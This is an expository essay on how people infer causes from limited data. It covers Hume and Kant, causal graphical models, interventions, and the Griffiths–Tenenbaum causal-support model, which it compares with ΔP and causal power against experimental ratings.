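# How people infer causes from fragmentary observations: causal graphs and the Bayesian account

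## What a causal graph says and what causal induction asks

Causal induction is the inference of causes from observed events. For example, a parent works out that a new soap is giving a child a rash, or a driver works out which switch dims the dashboard. These inferences interest psychologists and philosophers because the conclusions seem to go beyond the evidence. The parent may have seen the soap and the rash together twice, on days when many other things also happened, and never saw the soap cause the rash, but is still often right.

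The psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, explain this as a kind of statistical reasoning. People weigh candidate causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects) against what they have seen, and what they already know about the world determines which graphs they consider.

### Two older traditions

David Hume gave the classic statement of this difficulty in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first ball move and then the second, but we perceive nothing that connects the two motions. Events "seem conjoined, but never connected." Hume traced the idea of a connection to repetition. Once one kind of event has always followed another, the mind moves by habit from the first to expecting the second, and the feeling of this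 transition is the only source of the idea. He also held that a single experiment, however accurate, does not justify a general rule, yet people seem to infer such rules from single cases in everyday life.

Hume held that we cannot see one billiard ball cause another to move. Many people's first reaction is that he was wrong, since anyone can see the first ball send the second one off, and the psychologist Albert Michotte supported this objection with simple animations. When one object slides up to a stationary one and stops on contact, and the second then moves away, viewers report a clear impression that the blow produced the movement. In *Revisiting Hume in the 21st century*, Ichien and Cheng reply with another of Michotte's experiments, in which the second object swings to and fro before the first arrives, and the collision comes just as it is about to move off again. The two displays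 are identical from the moment of impact, but viewers of this one do not have the impression of launching. Ichien and Cheng argue that if the causing were there in the display, viewers should see it both times.

They also argue from physics that the same collision can look like A launching B, B launching A, or each ball rebounding from the other, depending on the observer's steady speed.

I'm not sure the first argument would move a determined opponent, who could say that surroundings affect what people see quite generally.

 

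But a weaker claim is enough for Hume's problem to remain. The eye receives positions and times, and we still have to explain how the viewer gets from these to a cause.

Hume's heirs in psychology explain it by covariation: people keep track of how often an effect occurs with a candidate cause and how often without it. A rival tradition holds that people rely on what they know about mechanisms, the means by which one thing acts on another. Psychologists often trace this second tradition to Immanuel Kant, who agreed with Hume that observed regularities never amount to necessity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) quotes Kant's example of a body that grows warm whenever the sun has shone on it long enough. So far this is only a regularity in someone's perceptions. To judge that the sun causes the warmth is to treat the regularity as a necessary rule,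 valid for everyone, and for Kant the concept that makes such a judgment possible comes from the understanding and not from experience. (Scholars agree neither on whether this answers Hume nor on what exactly the answer is.)

The connection between Kant and the psychologists is loose, because Kant was concerned with the general concept of a cause and the psychologists with quite specific knowledge. In a classic study that Griffiths and Tenenbaum recount, Thomas Shultz found that young children expect a lamp rather than a fan to produce a spot of light, and a fan rather than a tuning fork to blow out a candle.

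Neither covariation nor knowledge of mechanisms is enough by itself. A falling barometer covaries closely with storms but does not cause them. As for knowledge of mechanisms, Glymour (2003) points out in *Learning, prediction and causal Bayes nets* that unless it is innate, people must at some stage have learned it from observations and interventions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum want an account that uses both, and their model case is Edmond Halley. In 1695 Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths about 76 years apart. Under Newton's physics, these could have been three comets on parabolic orbits or one comet that kept returning on an ellipse. The similar paths and regular interval favoured a single comet, which later returned as expected. Halley reached this causal conclusion from three observations, which would have been far too few without Newton's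 theory.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum offer this account at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level. It specifies the problem a learner faces and what an ideal solution would look like, but not the mental steps people take to reach a solution. How much such an account explains is disputed.

### A graph with numbers

A causal graphical model consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule that gives the probability of each variable from its direct causes. The arrows alone make up the causal structure.

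A simple causal graph might have three variables, each true or false on a given day: the air pressure is low (L), an unreliable barometer reads low (B), and a storm follows (S). Low pressure affects the barometer and brings storms, so arrows run from L to B and from L to S. No arrow joins B and S. In this invented example, pressure is low on 40% of days. The barometer reads low on 80% of low-pressure days and 30% of other days. Storms follow 60% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days.

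These five numbers fix the probability of every combination of the three variables, because the joint probability factorises, that is, it breaks up into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(L, B, S) = P(L) × P(B | L) × P(S | L)

The vertical bar means "given". For a day with low pressure, a low reading and a storm, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.192. Calculating the product for each combination and multiplying by 1,000 gives the following counts for 1,000 days.

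| Pressure | Barometer | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | reads low | 192 | 128 |
| low | does not read low | 48 | 32 |
| not low | reads low | 18 | 162 |
| not low | does not read low | 42 | 378 |

Without the graph, describing the eight combinations would take seven separate probabilities, because the eighth follows from the rest. The missing arrow between B and S reduces the number needed to five, and the reduction grows quickly as variables are added.

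The saving is justified by the Markov condition, which states that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of all other variables except its direct and indirect effects. In the table, storms follow 192 of the 320 low readings and 48 of the 80 other readings on low-pressure days, which is 60% in both cases. On the remaining days, the figure is 10% in both cases, so once the pressure is known, the barometer reading does not help predict storms. The condition holds only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables, and people's judgments do not always follow it.

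The arrows in a causal graph may not form a loop. When two things affect each other, as income and spending do, the usual remedy is to split each into a series of variables over time, so that this month's income affects next month's spending, and so on (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*).

### Chains, common causes and common effects

The barometer graph is a common cause, in which one variable has two effects. Two other arrangements are equally important. In a chain, one variable causes a second, which causes a third. In a common effect, two variables both cause a third.

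Suppose someone mistakenly believes that a low barometer reading lowers the pressure and that low pressure brings storms. This theory is a chain from B to L to S, and 1,000 days of records cannot refute it. The chain's probabilities come from the table. A low reading has probability 0.5, low pressure has probability 0.64 after a low reading and 0.16 after any other reading, and the storm probabilities are the same as before. For a low reading, low pressure and a storm, the chain gives 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.192, exactly as the common cause did, and the other seven combinations match as well. The reverse chain, in which storms lower the pressure and the pressure moves the barometer's needle, also fits perfectly.

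Verma and Pearl (1990) showed why in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. The probability of L and B together is the same whichever variable you start from, so P(L) × P(B | L) equals P(B) × P(L | B), and any probabilities that fit one graph can be converted into probabilities that fit the other. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl also gave a test that needs no arithmetic. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same places where arrows meet at one variable from two causes not directly joined by an arrow.

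A common effect differs from the other two structures because two arrows meet at the same variable. If barometer readings and storms were unconnected causes of low pressure, they would be independent of each other overall. In the table, storms follow 42% of low readings and 18% of other readings, which rules out a common effect. Correlations therefore give some information about causes, but not enough to determine every arrow.

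Once a common effect has been observed, learning that one of its causes was present makes another cause less probable, which is called explaining away. Suppose a better barometer reads low whenever the pressure is low, and its only flaw is that the needle sticks at low on 10% of days, independently of the pressure. The reading is low on 46% of days, so a low reading raises the probability of low pressure from 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.46, or about 0.87. If the owner then finds that the needle is stuck, the reading no longer gives any information about the pressure, and the probability returns to 0.40.

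Explaining away depends on the causes being substitutes, so that either one can produce the effect. If both were needed, finding one could make the other more likely. Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate the ordinary case with a university that admits some students for ability and others because their parents donate. Even if wealth and ability are unrelated in the population, admitted students with rich parents are less able on average than other admitted students.

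### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. This makes it possible to distinguish graphs that fit the observations equally well. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) illustrate this in *Seeing Versus Doing* with the barometer. Its reading helps predict the weather, but pushing the needle does not change the weather.

To compute the result of an intervention, one deletes every arrow into the variable, sets it to the chosen value and leaves the rest of the model alone. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this formalism, calls the operation graph surgery and writes it with the word "do". In the common-cause graph, seeing a low reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.30 to 0.42, because the reading is evidence of low pressure. Setting the needle to low deletes the arrow from pressure to barometer, so the reading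 is no longer evidence about pressure and the probability of a storm stays at 0.30. If the chain instead ran from barometer to pressure to storm, there would be no arrow into the barometer to delete, and setting the needle to low would raise the probability to 0.42.

| Causal structure | Storm, reading seen low | Storm, reading set low | Storm, pressure set low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure causes reading and storm | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
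| Reading causes pressure, pressure causes storm | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Storm causes pressure, pressure causes reading | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

One intervention is not always enough to identify the correct graph. Moving the barometer's needle rules out the graph in which the barometer controls the weather, but ruling out the third graph would require changing the air pressure.

By Waldmann and Hagmayer's conditions, a deliberate act counts as an intervention only if it forces a value on the variable, is independent of whatever else causes the outcome, and does not affect the outcome by some other route. A barometer owner who moves the needle only when the sky looks dark breaks the second condition and will find that moving it predicts storms. An intervention also doesn't need a person acting on purpose. Ambuehl and colleagues cite the American draft lottery, which sent men into the army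 by chance and so separated military service from the social background that usually goes with it. Some philosophers define causation in terms of interventions. Alison Gopnik's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the definition that X is causally related to Y if and only if an intervention that changes X will change Y.

People do distinguish between observing a variable and intervening on it. Waldmann and Hagmayer taught participants about substances in animals' blood, purely by observation. In one model, substance P raised both H and X, and X in turn raised S. P was high in half the animals. Every link was certain, so in the observed cases a high H always went with a high S. If an animal is observed to have a high H, the probability that its S is high is therefore 100%. If someone injects H, however, the high H gives no information about P, so the probability is 50%,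 even though no participant had seen a high H with a low S.

Across four experiments, participants' predictions differed between seeing and doing, and varied with the structure of the model and the strength of its links. Theories that reduce causal knowledge to learned associations have difficulty explaining this, since H and S were perfectly associated and participants still did not expect S to appear every time H was injected.

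### From events back to graphs

So far we have taken the graph as given and derived probabilities from it. Causal induction is the reverse problem, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum define as identifying the causal graphical model that generated the observed data.

Their tool is Bayes' rule. Let h be a hypothesis, here a graph with its probabilities, and let D be the data. The hypothesis space is the set of all the hypotheses under consideration. Each has a prior, P(h), its probability before the data come in, and a likelihood, P(D | h), the probability of those data if the hypothesis is true. The rule turns these into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

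P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / (the sum of P(D | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the space)

The common cause and the chain, in which the barometer controls the weather, each start with a prior of 0.5. Someone sets the needle to low, and a storm follows. The likelihood of the storm is 0.42 under the chain and 0.30 under the common cause, so the posterior of the chain is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.15), or about 0.58. The chain is an odd theory, but its probability should rise slightly because the storm was more likely under it.

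Suppose the experimenter goes on and gets three storms in ten settings, just the rate that the common cause predicts. Starting again from 0.5, the chain falls only to about 0.42. It takes something like a hundred settings with thirty storms to push it down to 0.04. Passive watching does even less, because equivalent graphs give every observation the same likelihood, and a thousand days of records leave the two theories exactly where they started. (Graphs that are not equivalent do respond to watching: in an example from Ambuehl and colleagues, a single observation of three variables lifts a common effect from 0.5 to 0.68 against a chain.)

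People can reject the hypothesis that the barometer controls the weather without seeing a hundred trials. Someone who knows what instruments are gives it a prior probability of 0.01 or much less, and the first storm raises a prior of 0.01 only to 0.014. In small samples, the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

Constraint-based learning, an alternative to the Bayesian approach, tests which variables are independent of each other, with and without holding others fixed, and then deduces which graphs could have produced that pattern. Bayesian structure learning instead computes a probability, or degree of belief, for every graph in the hypothesis space, so it can combine prior knowledge with evidence from even a single case.

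From the table of 1,000 days, a constraint-based learner could narrow the possibilities to the common cause and the two chains, but could not choose among them. It must also assume that no independence is accidental, as one would be if a cause acted by two routes whose effects happened to cancel exactly. The method is appealing as psychology partly because it requires no special knowledge of the domain, so the same procedure works for weather and for blood chemistry. But it needs a lot of data, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum object that people infer causes from samples too small for any statistical test to reach significance.

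Standard Bayesian algorithms also need a great deal of data. They consider every possible graph, and there are 25 graphs on three variables, 543 on four and 29,281 on five. They also let causes combine in any way, and their priors either treat all graphs equally or mildly favor simple ones. Griffiths and Tenenbaum therefore add a causal theory, which is abstract knowledge that generates a much smaller set of hypotheses, as Newton's physics did for Halley. If the theory is wrong, the same calculation can lead a person to a false conclusion that no amount of further experience will correct.

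## Whether a cause exists and how strong it is

The simplest problem in causal induction has one candidate cause, one effect and two possible graphs, one with an arrow from cause to effect and one without. *Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) begins with a fever outbreak that James Currie treated as a ship's surgeon and reported in 1798. Sixteen people fell ill and two died. Currie doused seven of the sixteen with cold water every day, and all seven recovered. The table below shows the outcomes, assuming nobody else had the treatment.

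| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water | 7 | 0 |
| No cold water | 7 | 2 |

Whether cold water helps at all is a question of causal structure, and how often it saves a patient who would otherwise have died is a question of causal strength. Strength has a value to estimate only if there is an arrow from cold water to survival. Scientists use a significance test to decide whether there is an effect and a separate measure for its size. A large effect in a small sample may be due to chance, and a tiny effect can be beyond doubt if the sample is huge.

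### Two measures of strength

The simplest measure of strength is ΔP, the probability of the effect with the cause minus its probability without the cause. Writing e for the effect and c for the cause,

ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | not c)

For Currie's patients, ΔP is 7/7 − 7/9, or about 0.22. Psychologists have used ΔP as a model of causal judgment since the 1960s. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of how animals and people learn associations, also converges to ΔP after long training.

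The psychologist Patricia Cheng rejected ΔP in 1997, arguing that it measures covariation and not causation. Griffiths and Tenenbaum illustrate the difference with two imaginary experiments, each on 60 mice that receive an injection and 60 that do not. In one, 36 injected mice and 30 uninjected mice express a certain gene. In the other, with a different chemical and gene, all 60 injected mice and 54 uninjected mice do. ΔP is 0.1 in both experiments. Without the injection, about 30 of the injected mice in the first experiment would not have expressed the gene, and the chemical changed the outcome for only six of them. In the second experiment, only six of the injected mice would not have expressed the gene without the injection, and the chemical changed the outcome for all of them.

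Cheng's measure, causal power, follows from a few assumptions about how causes work. Other causes are always present in the background, and together they produce the effect with probability w₀. The candidate cause, when present, produces it with probability w₁. Neither the candidate nor the background can prevent the effect, and they act independently of each other. The background is the same whether or not the candidate is present, which researchers call "no confounding".

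Without the candidate, the effect then occurs with probability w₀. With the candidate, the effect fails to occur only if both causes fail, which has probability (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁). Therefore

P(e | c) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) = w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁

This functional form is the noisy-OR. If both strengths are 1, it reduces to the logical "or", where the effect occurs whenever at least one cause is present. Subtracting w₀, which equals P(e | not c), leaves ΔP = w₁(1 − w₀), and dividing gives

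causal power = w₁ = ΔP / (1 − P(e | not c))

The mice have a causal power of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.1/0.1 = 1 in the second. Cold water also has a causal power of 1, because the two deaths were both among the untreated. If the effect always occurs without the cause, the formula divides zero by zero and causal power has no value. (A cause that prevents its effect needs another functional form and another formula, which belong with causal theories.)

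### Both measures take the arrow for granted

Psychologists have run many experiments to decide between ΔP and causal power. Tenenbaum and Griffiths showed in *Structure learning in human causal induction* that both are maximum-likelihood estimates of the same quantity, the strength w₁ on the graph that contains the arrow. A maximum-likelihood estimate is the value that makes the observed data most probable.

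The proof is short. Let p₁ and p₀ be the observed proportions of trials with the effect when the cause is present and absent, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of trials. Let q₁ and q₀ be the corresponding probabilities according to the graph. The logarithm of the probability of the data is

n₁[p₁ log q₁ + (1 − p₁) log(1 − q₁)] + n₀[p₀ log q₀ + (1 − p₀) log(1 − q₀)]

Each bracket is largest when q equals p, so the best strengths are those that reproduce the observed proportions exactly. If the causes combine linearly, the candidate adds a fixed amount to the probability of the effect, so q₀ = w₀ and q₁ = w₀ + w₁. The best w₁ is then p₁ − p₀, which is ΔP. With the noisy-OR, the same matching gives causal power. The two measures therefore differ because they assume different functional forms. The linear form is less natural, since a cause that adds 0.3 to the probability would push it above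 1 when the background already gives 0.9.

Both measures estimate the arrow's strength, and neither shows whether the arrow exists. The psychologist David Shanks puts ΔP for smoking and lung cancer at about 0.00083, yet nobody doubts the connection. Both measures also ignore the amount of data. Each equals 0.5 whether the effect occurs in 2 of 4 trials with the cause and none of 4 without it, or in 25 of 50 trials with the cause and none of 50 without it.

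### Causal support

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's alternative compares the two graphs. Causal support is the logarithm of how much better the data are predicted by a graph with the arrow than by one without it:

causal support = log [ P(D | arrow) / P(D | no arrow) ]

It is positive when the data D favour the arrow and negative when they count against it. The ratio inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the prior odds of the arrow gives the posterior odds.

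The strengths are unknown, so the probability of the data under each graph must be averaged over all the values they might take. Causal support gives equal weight to every value of w₀ and w₁ between 0 and 1. Later work refined this with informative priors, which favour some strengths over others.

Take four trials with the cause and four without, and suppose the effect occurs on all four with the cause and on none without it. If there is no arrow, all eight trials depend on w₀ alone:

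P(D | no arrow) = ∫ w₀⁴(1 − w₀)⁴ dw₀ = 1/630 ≈ 0.0016

All the integrals here run from 0 to 1. If the arrow exists, the four trials with the cause follow the noisy-OR:

P(D | arrow) = ∫∫ [w₀ + (1 − w₀)w₁]⁴ (1 − w₀)⁴ dw₁ dw₀

As w₁ goes from 0 to 1, the quantity in square brackets rises linearly from w₀ to 1, so the inner integral is its average fourth power, (1 + w₀ + w₀² + w₀³ + w₀⁴)/5. Multiplying by (1 − w₀)⁴ and integrating over w₀ gives 25/504, or about 0.0496. The likelihood ratio is 630 × 25/504 = 31.25.

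If the effect never occurs on any of the eight trials, the graph without the arrow gives ∫ (1 − w₀)⁸ dw₀ = 1/9. The graph with the arrow gives

∫∫ [(1 − w₀)(1 − w₁)]⁴ (1 − w₀)⁴ dw₁ dw₀ = 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45

so the ratio is 0.2. If the effect occurs on all eight trials, the graph without the arrow gives ∫ w₀⁸ dw₀, which is again 1/9. With the arrow, the probability is

∫ w₀⁴ (1 + w₀ + w₀² + w₀³ + w₀⁴)/5 dw₀ = (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9)/5 ≈ 0.149

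and the ratio is about 1.34.

| Effect with cause | Effect without cause | ΔP | Causal power | Likelihood ratio for the arrow | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/4 | 0/4 | 1 | 1 | 31.25 | 3.44 |
| 0/4 | 0/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 4/4 | 4/4 | 0 | undefined | 1.34 | 0.29 |

The last two rows differ, even though the cause made no difference in either, because a cause's influence is visible only when the effect would not have happened anyway. When the effect never happens, the cause could have produced it in any of four trials but did not. A strong cause would almost certainly have produced it at least once, and averaged over all strengths, the chance of four failures is one in five. When the effect always happens, the trials hardly count against the cause, because the background alone could account for every occurrence. The ratio is slightly above 1 because the background might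 not always produce the effect. In that case the four occurrences without the cause were partly luck, and an active cause would make the four occurrences with it less of a coincidence.

Currie's table gives a ratio of about 2.6 in favor of an arrow from cold water to recovery. Someone who started with even odds that cold water helps would end with a probability of 0.72. The estimated causal power of cold water is the highest possible, but seven recoveries are not surprising when most untreated patients recover too.

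The same calculation explains a pattern of ratings that neither measure of strength can explain. Tenenbaum and Griffiths gave students the results of imaginary studies like those with the mice, in which some animals received a chemical and others did not, and asked them for ratings from 0 to 20.

| Gene expressed with chemical | Without chemical | ΔP | Causal power | Likelihood ratio for the arrow | Mean rating |
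|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40/100 | 0/100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | about 3 trillion | 14.9 |
| 7/100 | 0/100 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| 53/100 | 46/100 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 4.9 |

ΔP is the same for the last two studies, and causal power ranks them in the wrong order. Tenenbaum and Griffiths attribute this problem to two meanings of "the probability that C causes E". The phrase can mean the probability that C produces E on a given occasion, or the probability that C is a cause of E at all. Chance could easily explain a difference of 53 versus 46 between two groups of a hundred, but it is a less plausible explanation for seven versus none.

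### What people's ratings follow

Marc Buehner and Cheng ran what has become the main test of these models. Participants learned about viruses that had or had not been exposed to a type of ray, and rated how strongly the ray caused mutation, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (every time). Each data set had eight exposed and eight unexposed viruses, shown one at a time. The 15 sets covered every combination of base rate (the effect's probability without the cause) and non-negative ΔP in steps of 0.25.

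The results partly supported both sides of the old dispute. When ΔP stayed at 0.25 and the base rate fell, ratings fell, as causal power predicts. When the effect always occurred in the presence of the cause, ratings rose with ΔP even though causal power stayed at 1.

When ΔP was zero, ratings also fell as the base rate fell, which psychologists call the frequency illusion or the outcome-density effect. Neither measure of strength predicts this, but causal support does, as you can see from the calculation for Buehner and Cheng's five tables with a ΔP of zero. The last column assumes even prior odds.

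| Effect with cause and without | Likelihood ratio for the arrow | Probability of the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 8/8 and 8/8 | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| 6/8 and 6/8 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 4/8 and 4/8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2/8 and 2/8 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0/8 and 0/8 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

As the base rate falls, more of the exposed viruses would have stayed unmutated without the ray. The ray therefore has more chances to cause a mutation, and its failures are stronger evidence against it. On this account, a higher base rate weakens the evidence against a cause but never strengthens the evidence for it.

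In their 2009 paper, Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared five models with these ratings using rank-order correlations, which measure how closely the model and the people agreed on the order of the 15 tables. In 2005 they had used ordinary correlations after allowing for uneven use of the rating scale. The chi-square statistic in the table is the standard test of whether two variables are independent. The "generic" Bayesian model also compares the two graphs, but it lets the cause raise or lower the effect's probability.

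| Model | Rank-order correlation (2009) | Linear correlation after rescaling (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison of graphs, noisy-OR | .961 | .968 |
| Causal power | .942 | .881 |
| ΔP | .883 | .889 |
| Chi-square | .880 | .889 |
| Bayesian comparison of graphs, generic | .876 | not given |

The Bayesian comparison with the noisy-OR fits best by either measure, but its lead over causal power shrinks from .087 to .019 when only the order matters. With 15 data points, a gap of .019 would be weak evidence. The five tables with a ΔP of zero are better evidence, because they test a pattern that the rival models cannot produce. The generic model's poor fit shows that comparing graphs is not enough, and that the learner must also assume that the candidate, if it is a cause, raises the probability of the effect.

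Klaus Lober and Shanks found another pattern of this kind, though they gave it little weight. They showed people summaries in which the effect occurred in 30 of 30 trials with the cause and 18 of 30 without it, in 24 of 30 and 12 of 30, or in 12 of 30 and 0 of 30. ΔP is 0.4 in all three cases and causal power falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.4, but people rated the middle case lowest. Causal support is also lowest there, because differences between proportions in the middle of the range arise more easily by chance. Griffiths and Tenenbaum followed this up with 108 students and found the same dip when ΔP was 0.40 and when it was 0.07. At 0.02 they found no clear dip, and causal support had predicted none.

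However, causal support did not fit the ratings best overall in that experiment. Its correlation with them was .952, compared with .965 for chi-square and .943 for ΔP. In an earlier version with 35 students, causal support fitted clearly worse than either of those measures. Causal power fitted poorly both times. These data are good evidence that people consider whether an apparent effect could be due to chance, but they do not show that people do so exactly as causal support describes.

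Sample size gives a more direct test, because larger samples with the same proportions change the evidence that a cause exists but not the estimate of its strength. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to rank cards describing studies by how likely the chemical seemed to cause gene expression, from least to most. On three cards, the gene was expressed in half the treated mice and none of the untreated mice, with 4, 20 or 50 mice in each group. Seventeen people ranked these in order of increasing sample size. On three other cards with the same group sizes, the gene was expressed in no mice, and 16 people ranked these in order of decreasing sample size. Causal support predicts both orders. When the gene is expressed in none of the n mice in each group, the likelihood ratio is 1/(n + 1), so it falls from 1/5 to 1/21 to 1/51. Chi-square is zero for all three of those cards, so it does not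 predict their order. Peter White had earlier varied the total number of observations and found no reliable effect, but his participants could give several studies the same rating, which may have hidden one.

People also draw conclusions when half the table is empty. Suppose a doctor reports that one patient with a rare disease recovered after a new treatment, then that three did, and then that twenty did, with no data on untreated patients. ΔP and causal power can't be calculated here, because nobody knows how often patients recover without the treatment. The likelihood ratio can be, and after n treated patients have all recovered it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1), which is 1.5 for one patient, 2.08 for three and 3.65 for twenty. It grows slowly because a high natural recovery rate would explain the recoveries almost as well. If twenty untreated patients then all stay ill, the ratio rises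 to about 13 billion. When 20 people ranked these stages by the strength of the evidence, 15 gave exactly the same order as the likelihood ratio.

A table of this kind also leaves out much of what people learn from, since causes may come in amounts and effects may be rates. In another of the 2005 experiments, participants learned how many particles a substance emitted per minute inside and outside an electrical field. For the same increase, they were less sure that the field was responsible when the substance already emitted many particles without it. This reverses the usual influence of the base rate. The reversal makes sense because a rate has no upper limit that could hide a cause's influence, and chance differences are larger when the base rate is higher. The difference in rates, the counterpart of ΔP here, does not predict this change in confidence.

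In *A rational model of causal induction with continuous causes*, Pacer and Griffiths extended causal support to causes that vary in amount, such as coffee. They reanalysed ratings that Jessecae Marsh and Woo-kyoung Ahn had collected using images that varied along a continuous scale. The extended model's predictions correlated with the ratings at .966, while no model that first sorted the images into "cause" and "no cause" did better than .679. A standard regression test reached .984, so the result favours models that use the amounts, but not causal support over other such models. Pacer and Griffiths then ran a new experiment to distinguish between the continuous models, and report that theirs fit the results best.

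### Two meta-analyses

Researchers who build a model usually choose the data used to demonstrate it. Two groups therefore compared many models across many experiments in 2007, and they reached different conclusions about the Bayesian model. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) describe both comparisons.

Masasi Hattori and Mike Oaksford tested 41 models on 143 tables from five sets of experiments, all with causes that could produce an effect but not prevent it. They calculated a correlation within each set and averaged the five. Causal support came fifth among the 34 models with no adjustable parameters, ahead of causal power and ΔP. Two of the four models above it were rules of thumb that take a weighted sum of the four cells, with weights from earlier experiments. The other two were versions of Hattori and Oaksford's own proposed model.

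José Perales and Shanks calculated one correlation across 114 tables from eight sets of experiments, some of which also appear in the other analysis, and causal support did worst.

| Model | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the four cells | .94 |
| Bayesian model, as revised by Griffiths and Tenenbaum | .93 |
| Causal power | .92 |
| ΔP | .89 |
| Causal support, as Perales and Shanks applied it | .81 |

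Griffiths and Tenenbaum replied that the test had applied their model to a question it did not cover. Many of the experiments did not specify whether the cause produced or prevented the effect, and participants gave ratings from −100 to 100. Causal support, as they had defined it, can be computed only when the direction is given, and its values do not map naturally onto that scale. Their revised model has three graphs: no arrow, an arrow that produces the effect, and an arrow that prevents it. The predicted rating is 100 times the probability of the productive arrow minus 100 times the probability of the preventive one. When the instructions specified the direction, they used the matching two-graph version. These changes raised the correlation to .93.

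The objection is fair. A learner who does not know which way a cause works should consider both possibilities, and the three-graph model follows from the theory without any fitted numbers. But Griffiths and Tenenbaum repaired the model after seeing it fail, and they chose both the graphs and the rule that turns probabilities into ratings. The repair removed a piece of evidence against their model, but the model leads causal power by only .01, and the weighted sum still does slightly better. They point out that the weighted sum depends on several fitted weights with no rationale behind them. That is a reason to prefer the Bayesian model as an explanation, but it does not show that the model predicts better.

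The 114 tables also don't settle whether people judge existence or strength. Hongjing Lu and colleagues obtained a similarly high correlation from a Bayesian model that estimates strength and treats every value as equally likely at the start. So the meta-analysis supports a Bayesian treatment of uncertainty, which models of either existence or strength can have.

### What the question asks

People's ratings follow the probability that the arrow exists, even though Buehner and Cheng's scale, which ran from "does not cause" to "causes every time", seems to measure strength. Buehner and Cheng explained this by saying that people sometimes confuse their confidence in an estimate with the estimate itself. A strength estimated from two informative cases out of eight is unreliable, and this distorts the rating. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that people take the question to be whether the ray causes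 mutation, and that a rational answer combines the apparent strength of the cause with how certain it is.

Changing the question's wording helps separate these explanations. Buehner, Cheng and Deborah Clifford asked participants to imagine a mouse that did not express the gene before its injection, and to estimate the probability that it would afterwards. This probability is w₁ by definition, and the answers came closer to causal power. Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that if people could not distinguish confidence from strength, it is hard to see why this question should help them do so.

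People's judgments also depend on whether the question mentions causes. In 2009, Griffiths and Tenenbaum showed 47 people the usual tables, described as data on two species of mice, and asked how likely it was that the species differed in their probability of expressing a gene. The generic model, which has no preferred direction, fitted their answers best, with a rank-order correlation of .975 against .850 for the noisy-OR. Among 73 people who rated whether a chemical caused the gene to be expressed, the noisy-OR fitted best.

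Different people may also interpret the same question differently. When Buehner and colleagues sorted their original participants by their patterns of ratings, they found one group close to causal power (.902) and another close to ΔP (.968). Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that the noisy-OR model matched the first group more closely (.946), as the generic model did the second (.980). They suggest that everyone was judging evidence for a cause, but that some pictured a mechanism producing the effect and others only something that made a difference to it. This interpretation is neat, but they arrived at it after the fact, and group averages in such experiments may not describe any individual.

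A cleaner method is to ask about existence and strength separately. In *How multiple causes combine* (2015), 108 students saw records of patients who had taken allergy medicines and might have developed a headache. For each medicine, they chose between "produces headache", "has no influence" and "can't tell", then rated its strength from 0 to 100 and their confidence in that rating. At first, some medicines appeared only in pairs, so students could not tell which of the two was responsible. They were less certain whether such a medicine had any influence, and how much, than they were once the records included patients who had taken it without its partner. A version of causal support with two candidate causes, and therefore four graphs, captured this difference but not the uncertainty that arose when two medicines had a different effect together than separately.

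### Seeing causes that are not there

People often report a cause where ΔP is zero, which psychologists call illusory causation or a causal illusion. PsyPost's *The illusion of causality is linked to the belief in pseudoscience* (2020) describes an experiment in which 225 psychology students read 48 records of people with headaches. Of the 36 people who took a fictional Amazonian herb, 27 got better, and so did 9 of the 12 who did not. The recovery rate was 75% either way, but most students thought the herb had some effect. Those who saw a stronger effect tended to endorse more pseudoscientific beliefs.

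This may be only partly an error. For the herb, the likelihood ratio for the arrow is 0.56, so a Bayesian who started from even odds and reported the probability of an arrow on a scale from 0 to 100 would answer 36. That rating is positive because the evidence against the useless herb is still weak, not because the Bayesian believes the herb works. A scale that starts at zero also leaves no room for errors below zero, so every doubt or slip raises the average. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* argues that such scales exaggerate the effect.

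The revised model still predicts the illusion on its scale from −100 to 100, at least when the effect is common. When the effect occurs in 6 out of 8 cases both with and without the cause, the three-graph rule gives about +20, because a preventive cause would have had many chances to prevent the effect, while a productive cause would have had only two chances to produce it. When the effect occurs in 2 out of 8 cases both with and without the cause, the rule gives −20. The negative prediction seems harder to reconcile with *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, which reports that participants consistently saw a positive relation in experiments where ΔP was always zero.

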